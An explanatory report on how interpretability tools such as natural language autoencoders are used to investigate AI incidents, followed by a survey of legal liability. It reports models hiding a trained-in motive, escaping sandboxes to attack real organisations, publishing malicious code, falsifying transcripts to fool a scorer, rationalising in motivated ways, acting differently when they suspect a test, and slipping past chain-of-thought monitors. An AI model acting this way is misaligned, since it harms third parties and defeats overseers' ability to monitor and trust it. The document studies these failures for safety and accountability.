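where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. The text therefore carries most of what distinguishes one activation from another, but 20% to 40% of the variance is missing from it.

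The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. The researchers solved this by first training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the original texts and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the last token. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. However, the verbalizer starts by imitating another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

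The two models could still have developed a code that hides information in ordinary-looking words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

In the arithmetic case, the explanations suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and was relying on that result. The attribution graph later supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. But it may have had a plan earlier that the NLA failed to describe.

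NLAs require a lot of computing power. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation, which adds up to about five million tokens for every token of a 10,000-token transcript to be explained, so investigators usually have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

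### Editing an explanation

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test an explanation by changing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 continues the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's explanation already mentions a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ, as a steering vector:

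h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

This adds a push in the direction of the edit, with the push's length set to a fraction α of the activation's length. They applied it at that one token. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

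This shows that the direction affects the rhyme, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting vector made odd answers much more common than a random vector did. The edit didn't mention any specific number that the vector could have made more likely, so the vector probably changed how the model represented the reward.

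### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs can reveal a motive that a model hides. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 flaws in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these supposed flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

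Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether auditing agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could discover that the model they were auditing knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

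The improvement is large, but agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. An NLA trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, but one trained on activations from two thirds of the way through described only the individual habits. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, they often found the documents about the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help further.

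### Confabulation

NLAs often invent details. In the rabbit example, the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. In another case, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention.

Such errors are usually somewhat related to the subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text, broad themes were more often right than names or quotations. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to verify any single claim.

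The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. The loss only weakly penalizes them, because the reconstructor can still use an explanation that gets the theme right but the details wrong. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can make inferences that go beyond the activation. If an activation represents a shutdown notice and an affair, the verbalizer might add blackmail because that makes a plausible story. An SAE or a linear probe has much less capacity to invent details.

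These checks test statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. They do not measure how often an NLA is wrong when it describes a suspicion or an intention.

### Checking a reading

Since any of these tools can be wrong, researchers look for independent evidence, such as the effect of intervening on the model. Anthropic found in 2025 that a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the questions had a harmful framing. Steering a single refusal feature restored most of the accuracy, which is strong evidence that refusal was interfering with answers the model still had. Such tests also need a comparison with steering in random directions.

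Changing the prompt can test whether a particular detail in it mattered. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian even for the part of the user's message before the word "vodka". The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian, so the word wasn't needed to produce a Russian answer. This kind of test shows what the model would have done with a different prompt, but not how it produces its answer.

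Training data can show where a behaviour came from. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that English was not the user's native language, so the researchers looked for faulty training examples. They found some in which someone had translated the request into English but not the answer. Such examples explain why the model had this tendency, but they don't prove that the tendency caused any particular answer.

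Anyone who reruns a model to find out what it would have done has to reproduce the original conditions closely and run it many times. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, small changes to the prompt and to the settings for choosing words changed the result, and the effect did not seem to appear through Anthropic's public service.

### Beliefs without ground truth

None of these checks compares a reading with the model's actual belief, because nobody can observe a belief directly. A researcher can check an NLA's statement that the text mentions a white jacket by reading the text, but there is no equivalent way to check a statement that the model suspects it is being tested.

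Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by changing conditions that ought to make the suspicion stronger or weaker. They took explanations from 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses and counted the response as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 mentioned one. The measure changed as expected in all three experiments:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with ordinary use | Signs of awareness in 26% of problems on one coding test, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations |
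| Steering towards or away from awareness of a test | The measure rose or fell accordingly on all six tests |
| Rewriting test questions to be more realistic | The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests |

On seven of the 16 tests in the first comparison, more than 5% of responses showed signs of awareness although the model never mentioned a test in writing. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something like suspicion, but not that 26% is the true rate. Counting a response on the basis of any one of 50 explanations makes small errors add up. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware:

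1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

The measure can also underestimate awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a very long response.

Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion that a scenario is fake affects its behaviour by removing that suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in this scenario, and the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When Anthropic suppressed these and similar words in the model's activations, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on representing the scenario as fake, although suppressing so many words may have changed something else that led to the threats.

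A model's own account of what it was thinking is unreliable. Dehaene and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model's explanation of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it adds them. Asking afterwards can also prompt the model to notice something it had missed, and a deceptive model could lie.

Researchers come closest to having a known answer when they have trained a motive into the model themselves, as in the auditing game. But even then they can't be sure that the motive was active in a particular response, and investigators of real incidents have no planted motive to look for.

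A model may not always have a single belief to find. After the swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model named the language as French, continued the passage in Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage. Whether it believed the passage was in French depends on which of these behaviours counts as showing the belief.

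## What has internal evidence shown when real incidents were investigated?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated, so Anthropic said they had apparently taken these systems for part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation in a much longer assessment, saying it should not have based such strong claims "solely on what Claude said it believed".

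The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. There were four incidents:

| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
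| Internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Part of a sealed copy of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copying and deleting user data | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's system after failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

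Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The model may have had good reasons to believe it was in a simulation, believed it because of a bias, or had doubts it did not write down. The evidence is strongly against the first explanation but is much less useful for distinguishing between the other two.

### What Mythos 5 wrote

Mythos 5 was right at first to treat its environment as simulated, because the fictional company's network was a simulation. About 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, it reached the real internet but kept calling what it found simulated. At one point it wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups. One action later, it reasoned that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and continued.

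Anthropic showed the outputs that the model had received from its tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of actions. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and did not address whether the evidence was real in 27%.

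Some of this gap is expected, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that had seldom come up in the model's own reasoning, and they saw none of the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. A good simulation would also produce outputs that look real in isolation. How Mythos 5 handled contrary evidence is a clearer sign of bias. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although its plan led it to do things unlikely to be part of such an exercise, such as looking for cryptocurrency.

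Anthropic tested new model-based monitors that read chains of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claim that nothing real was at stake, but they caught the other incidents. A separate set of monitors, designed to block actions in real time, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### What it said when asked

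Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40%, just after a compaction, in which the model replaces its long history with a summary.

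Mythos 5 became more certain that it was in a simulation while it was collecting evidence that it was on the real internet, and less certain when a summary replaced its history. A steady belief would not produce this pattern. The peak at the start is the best behavioural evidence that the model could see the risk when it chose its plan.

Acknowledgements also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers framed the question as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But a promise of privacy may also suggest to the model that there is something to confess, so 27% is not necessarily more accurate than 13%.

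In some answers, the model admitted a small chance of real harm, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its plan in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less, though it had learned nothing new about the target. At least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of a belief, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

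### Running it again with different evidence

Researchers can also rerun the model from a chosen point with edited evidence and count what it does, so they don't have to depend on the model's own words, as both of these methods do. Anthropic tried this from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. When signs that the system was real were added, the model wrote that the system might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, the same as before. In one run, it wrote that it was looking at the real thing or a very complete simulation, "proceeding regardless".

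The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not seem to have been what permitted the action. But when the researchers added a line stating plainly that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. One possible explanation for both results is that doubt about whether the situation was real was enough for the model to keep going, even without a firm belief that it was simulated.

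The same method produced a different picture for each model:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Acted outside the sandbox | No clear change from about 45% |
| Internal research model | Name of the real company replaced with a fictitious one | Backed off within ten actions | 5.5% → 0% |
| Internal research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the system was real | Backed off within ten actions | 5.5% → 100% |
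| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company | 69% → 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the company | 69% → 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | Acted against the company | 69% → 0% |

The internal research model may have stopped by luck rather than good judgement when it recognised a real company during the incident. When the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped only 5.5% of the time.

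When asked, Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but wrongly said that it was authorised to enter the company's systems. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

Mythos 5 also kept going partly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without any reminder, it never stopped. A model that continues mainly because it has already started may produce whatever reasons fit, and an investigator who treats those reasons as the cause would reverse cause and effect.

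One weakness of these experiments is that the earlier harmful steps remain in the context, where they may encourage more.

### What its activations contained

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to look for direct evidence of unspoken doubt. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of texts. A high score for "perhaps" means that the model's state resembles the state that usually precedes "perhaps", whether or not the model writes the word.

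The tools gave three results for Mythos 5:

| Tool | Where the researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens | Sentences describing the environment as simulated | Words of uncertainty, such as "probably", elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA | 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated | A "this is real" signal in 44 (19%) |
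| NLA | 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated | A stable signal of rationalisation in 103 (4%) |

In the first two analyses, the model's text contained no hedging and no mention of the environment being real, so the tools were not simply repeating nearby words. For example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real payment page that had just loaded. For the third result, the researchers generated five NLA explanations of each answer and counted a signal as stable if at least three showed rationalisation on ten or more tokens. One explanation described an argument for the simulation as "building a justification for continuing".

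Anthropic says these results only "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state, and are inconclusive on their own. NLAs confabulate, and the T-lens gives only scores for single words. The phrase "building a justification for continuing" may also just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

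The "real" readings have a similar problem, because the verbalizer can add its own inferences. It started as a copy of Mythos 5, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the evidence to be real, so the word "real" may come from the verbalizer. In that case, the reading would show that information pointing to the real internet was present, which nobody disputes, but not that Mythos 5 doubted its own statement. A useful control would be to measure how often the same NLA produces "this is real" when a model is in a simulation and correctly says so. Anthropic reports a control for the T-lens figure but not for the 19%.

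There was a comparison for the internal research model. In 210 answers, that model said it would not act against a real target and then continued anyway. Ten of these had a stable rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This is the right kind of check, but it may have involved few answers. Only 15 of the model's promises not to proceed were followed by anything other than continuing. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, and rationalisation were just as common there, the chance of finding none would still be almost even:

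(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

Anthropic's change of mind therefore did not depend on the activations, since the case for biased reasoning would stand without them. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The activations bear on the narrower question of whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it left out, and they support the same conclusion as its inconsistent answers. Anthropic concluded that the model's confidence in the simulation was unjustified "and perhaps not genuine", but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

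The simpler story was repeated even after it was retracted. A day after the assessment appeared, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the environment had accidentally lied to the model, "and the model believed it".

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Mythos 5 was also involved in a separate incident in July 2026, during tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access. According to UK AISI, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The code was never accepted, and UK AISI's *Investigating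 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the PyPI incident. The model had strayed somewhat less from its task than in the PyPI incident, since it tried the permitted methods first.

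In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's own investigators, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. They stopped the run just before the model submitted its code. They then edited the summary of the model's earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After that, they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer.

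With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The gap between words and actions was wider than Anthropic found in the PyPI case, where one plain statement ended the original plan. Momentum might explain the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest output and the institute put its additions in a summary of past work. The tasks also differed, and neither organisation has tested this explanation.

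Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers keep such files too. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from a drive to complete the assigned task.

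Anthropic and the institute agree on most of this but disagree about why newer models behave better. In 100 simulated scenarios designed by the institute, Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious payload to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of samples. They cannot tell whether the models improved or just recognised the situation as a test.

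Anthropic has evidence about the training process that the institute lacks. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. But a model could recognise that test too, so the result is not conclusive.

Changing the model's activations would be a more direct test, as in the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes another test of Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic's report on it. The model misbehaved in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. When researchers steered it away from that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 9% of scenarios, though most settings gave 5% or less. Steering in random directions had no such effect. The previous model had misbehaved in about 11%, so awareness of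 the test explained some of the improvement but perhaps not all of it. The same experiment on Mythos 5.1 could show how much of its restraint remains when it doesn't suspect a test, but would require access to the model's weights.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Investigators had much less evidence after another incident that July. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident. According to Henry, they had a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

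Henry, who builds probes himself and wants developers to use them for monitoring, searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He says the same is true of OpenAI's 51-page report. This is good evidence that neither inquiry published any activation readings, though it doesn't rule out unreported work. METR also could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either, so the investigators could not ask that model follow-up questions or rerun it with different evidence. Of the four kinds of evidence in the Mythos 5 case, they had only what the agents had written.

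The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. According to Henry, METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful attempts.

Interpretability tools would not have removed this problem. Unless someone saved the activations at the time, an investigator has to recompute them by running the recorded text through the model. If the record is false, the recomputed activations will differ from those the model had during the incident.

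Monitoring written reasoning might still have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, but the monitor was not running at the time.

### Who holds the evidence

Incidents like these have changed what Anthropic's interpretability researchers work on. In the team's December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey describes a growing need to do "forensic investigation", find root causes and explain them clearly to the public. He writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its context drove its decisions, which he considers natural questions for interpretability. The team has invested heavily in this work and cites both of Anthropic's incident assessments as examples.

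In all three cases, the developer of the model had the most control over what anyone could examine:

| Incident | Who had the transcripts | Who had the model | Access for outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR: transcripts and interviews with staff, for eight weeks at first |
| UK AISI's tests | UK AISI, which shared them with Anthropic | Anthropic, for Mythos 5 | METR: transcripts |
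| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research: about 1,300 transcripts, but no queries to the main model |

Anthropic allows its employees to give METR confidential information, but both sides must agree to any extension beyond the eight weeks. In the institute's case, only a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts.

Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can read what Mythos 5 wrote and judge its reasoning. Readers would also need the NLA and the model's weights to check the 44 actions where the NLA suggested that the model knew better.

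## Does the law care what a model was thinking?

Nobody can sue Claude Mythos 5 for breaking into a security company's database, because the law treats a model as property. A claim has to name a person or an organisation, such as the developer, the business that deployed the model or the user who gave it the task. On criminal law, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that a model can carry out the act that makes up a crime, such as entering a protected computer, but cannot have the guilty mind that most crimes also require. A model's internal reasons therefore matter in court only when they help to prove something about a person or company, such as what a developer should have foreseen or why a bank refused a loan.

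Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. For example, a developer can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, and evidence about the model's internal state could support or undermine that argument.

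### Claims that could turn on a model's reasons

The rules differ between countries. This table simplifies them and mainly follows US law:

| Claim | What the claimant or prosecutor usually has to prove | What internal evidence might add |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, which caused the harm | Whether a check before release would have found the problem |
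| Product defect | The product was unsafe, for example because a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Whether the alternative design would have prevented the harm |
| Discrimination | Unequal treatment because of a characteristic such as sex, or an unjustified unequal effect | Whether the model inferred the characteristic and used it |
| Defamation | A false and damaging statement, published with the required degree of fault | Whether the company had a warning that the statement was false |
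| Offences that require intent | A guilty state of mind in a person | What that person knew about the model |

Negligence is the broadest of these claims. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it should be the main basis for holding AI developers liable, partly because it covers harm that happens outside any sale, such as the break-ins by Claude models during testing. A claimant normally has to show what the developer did wrong, and internal evidence could help. For example, a feature for deceiving customers might have been active in test conversations before release. If a reasonable developer would have checked for it, failing to check was careless, even if nobody at the company knew the feature was active.

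That kind of proof is expensive. Few people outside the leading AI companies have the expertise to testify, and Ramakrishnan notes that many who do used to work for those companies or depend on them for access to models. He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, for example, the family could get the case to a jury based on the chatbot's behaviour alone. The jury could, but need not, infer that the developer had been careless. The family would not need to know anything about the model's activations, though the developer might want to use them to argue that reasonable testing would not have revealed the problem.

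A model's reasons are harder to ignore when the harm is purely financial. Negligence law seldom compensates such losses, so a customer may have no claim against a developer whose badly tested sales agent commits something like fraud. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release models whose actions would be crimes or deliberate civil wrongs if a person did them. But a person who says something false in good faith does not commit fraud, and a sales agent that promises a non-existent refund may be hallucinating rather than lying.

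Ramakrishnan gives two versions of the duty, which treat this problem differently. In one passage he assumes a dishonest state of mind and asks whether the behaviour would be fraud if a human did it in that state of mind. In another, the behaviour has to meet all the elements of deceit, which normally include knowing that the statement is false or not caring whether it is true. Under this stricter version, a court would need some evidence of what the model represented as true.

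The law on product claims is moving away from questions about what a model was thinking. US courts have not decided whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product claim proceed after a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot took his own life. The court looked at how the company had designed the chatbot, and the parties later settled.

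The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The EU has adopted something close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence, but for defective products.

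Discrimination law comes closest to requiring the actual reason for a decision. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act bars employers from rejecting applicants because of race or sex. A model could infer an applicant's sex from the name of a women's college on her CV and mark her down for it. A claimant can often show this by changing the college's name and running the model again. Title VII also covers practices with an unjustified unequal effect, and such a claim starts by comparing outcomes, whatever the model's reasons were.

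In defamation law, the relevant state of mind is the publisher's. *Walters v. OpenAI* began when ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 because the journalist had not believed the claim and the radio host could not show that OpenAI had been negligent, had known the statement was false, or had recklessly ignored that possibility.

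Hallucination detectors could change such cases. If a company runs a probe like Goodfire's, the probe flags a claim about a real person as probably false, and the company's product shows the claim anyway, the claimant could argue that the company ignored a warning. The warning would matter because the company had it, not because the model "knew" the truth.

Criminal cases also depend on what people knew. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Gervais and Nay suggest in *The Phantom Agent* that prosecutors could focus on the decision to deploy a system, since recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They add that a company that declines to test an opaque system in a high-risk setting may be wilfully blind,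 which the law can treat as knowledge.

That last step goes further than the US Supreme Court did in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The court's test requires that the defendant believed a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company would not meet this test merely by never looking inside its model, but it might if it stopped an investigation because of what the early readings showed.

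These rules can make it risky for a company to inspect its own model, because a saved reading that suggests deception could later become evidence that the company knew of a danger. Ramakrishnan warns that liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm, which is especially worrying when society depends on them to discover the risks. He suggests extra penalties for developers who fail to investigate or disclose harmful incidents, and argues that regulation before release is urgently needed.

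### Intent without a mind

Gervais and Nay argue that courts don't have to decide whether a model has intentions, because they have never been able to observe anyone's intentions directly. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, through the people who act for them. On this view, courts use intent to decide who should bear the consequences of an act.

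Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional: whether the system acts on its own initiative, persists with a goal despite obstacles, leads people to rely on it, is hard to explain and operates in a high-risk setting. A court could find that these factors justify treating the behaviour as intentional for a tort claim but not for a criminal charge. Either way, the people and companies behind the system are responsible.

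In a test of persistence, an agent had to build a server with a login system while missing software, file errors and other failures were deliberately introduced. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. This shows persistence, but not that an agent intends the harm it causes along the way. An agent that keeps trying to repair a server might delete a customer's files as a deliberate step or without representing the loss at all, and its behaviour could look the same in both cases.

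Gervais and Nay would let a court draw conclusions against a company that controls a system but cannot reconstruct what the system did. They recommend logs, version control and a review after each incident. Their approach would reward companies that keep good records, but it could also reward those that present a confident explanation, even a false one generated by a natural language autoencoder.

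Mukherjee and Chang offer more specific substitutes for a state of mind. They use a system's pursuit of goals in place of intent, its predictions in place of foresight and its safety features in place of reasonable care. Their diagram connects these characteristics to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped them. In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Because the user never asked for the copying, a court can use the diagram to look for the design choices that led to it.

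Internal evidence proved useful in one of their cases, in which a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath it after a collision in October 2023. The car's sensors had detected and tracked her, but its software classified the event as a side collision and made the car pull over. Investigators could identify the mistake because the software used explicit categories that engineers had defined. Most of what a language model represents has no such labels, so an equally precise finding would require tools such as SAEs or probes.

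### Rights to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation even if they never sue. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

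National courts often asked for little detail. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria required companies to disclose only how much weight each factor had in general, not why a particular person got their result.

The Court of Justice required more in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade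 secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she can see.

This ruling does not require anyone to read a model's activations. But the word "actually" excludes a plausible reason invented after the event. When a language model makes the decision, the company may not know which principles the model applied, but it can run the model again with different data to see how the result changes.

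Borrowers have a further right under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that are only partly automated. US lenders have a narrower duty under Regulation B. They must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

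Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation that uses certain high-risk systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead in credit scoring.

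The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act does not require anyone to save activations. It specifies in detail what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as some uses of facial recognition. A log could therefore comply with the Act but leave out information an investigator would need to rerun a decision exactly, such as the random numbers used to choose each word.

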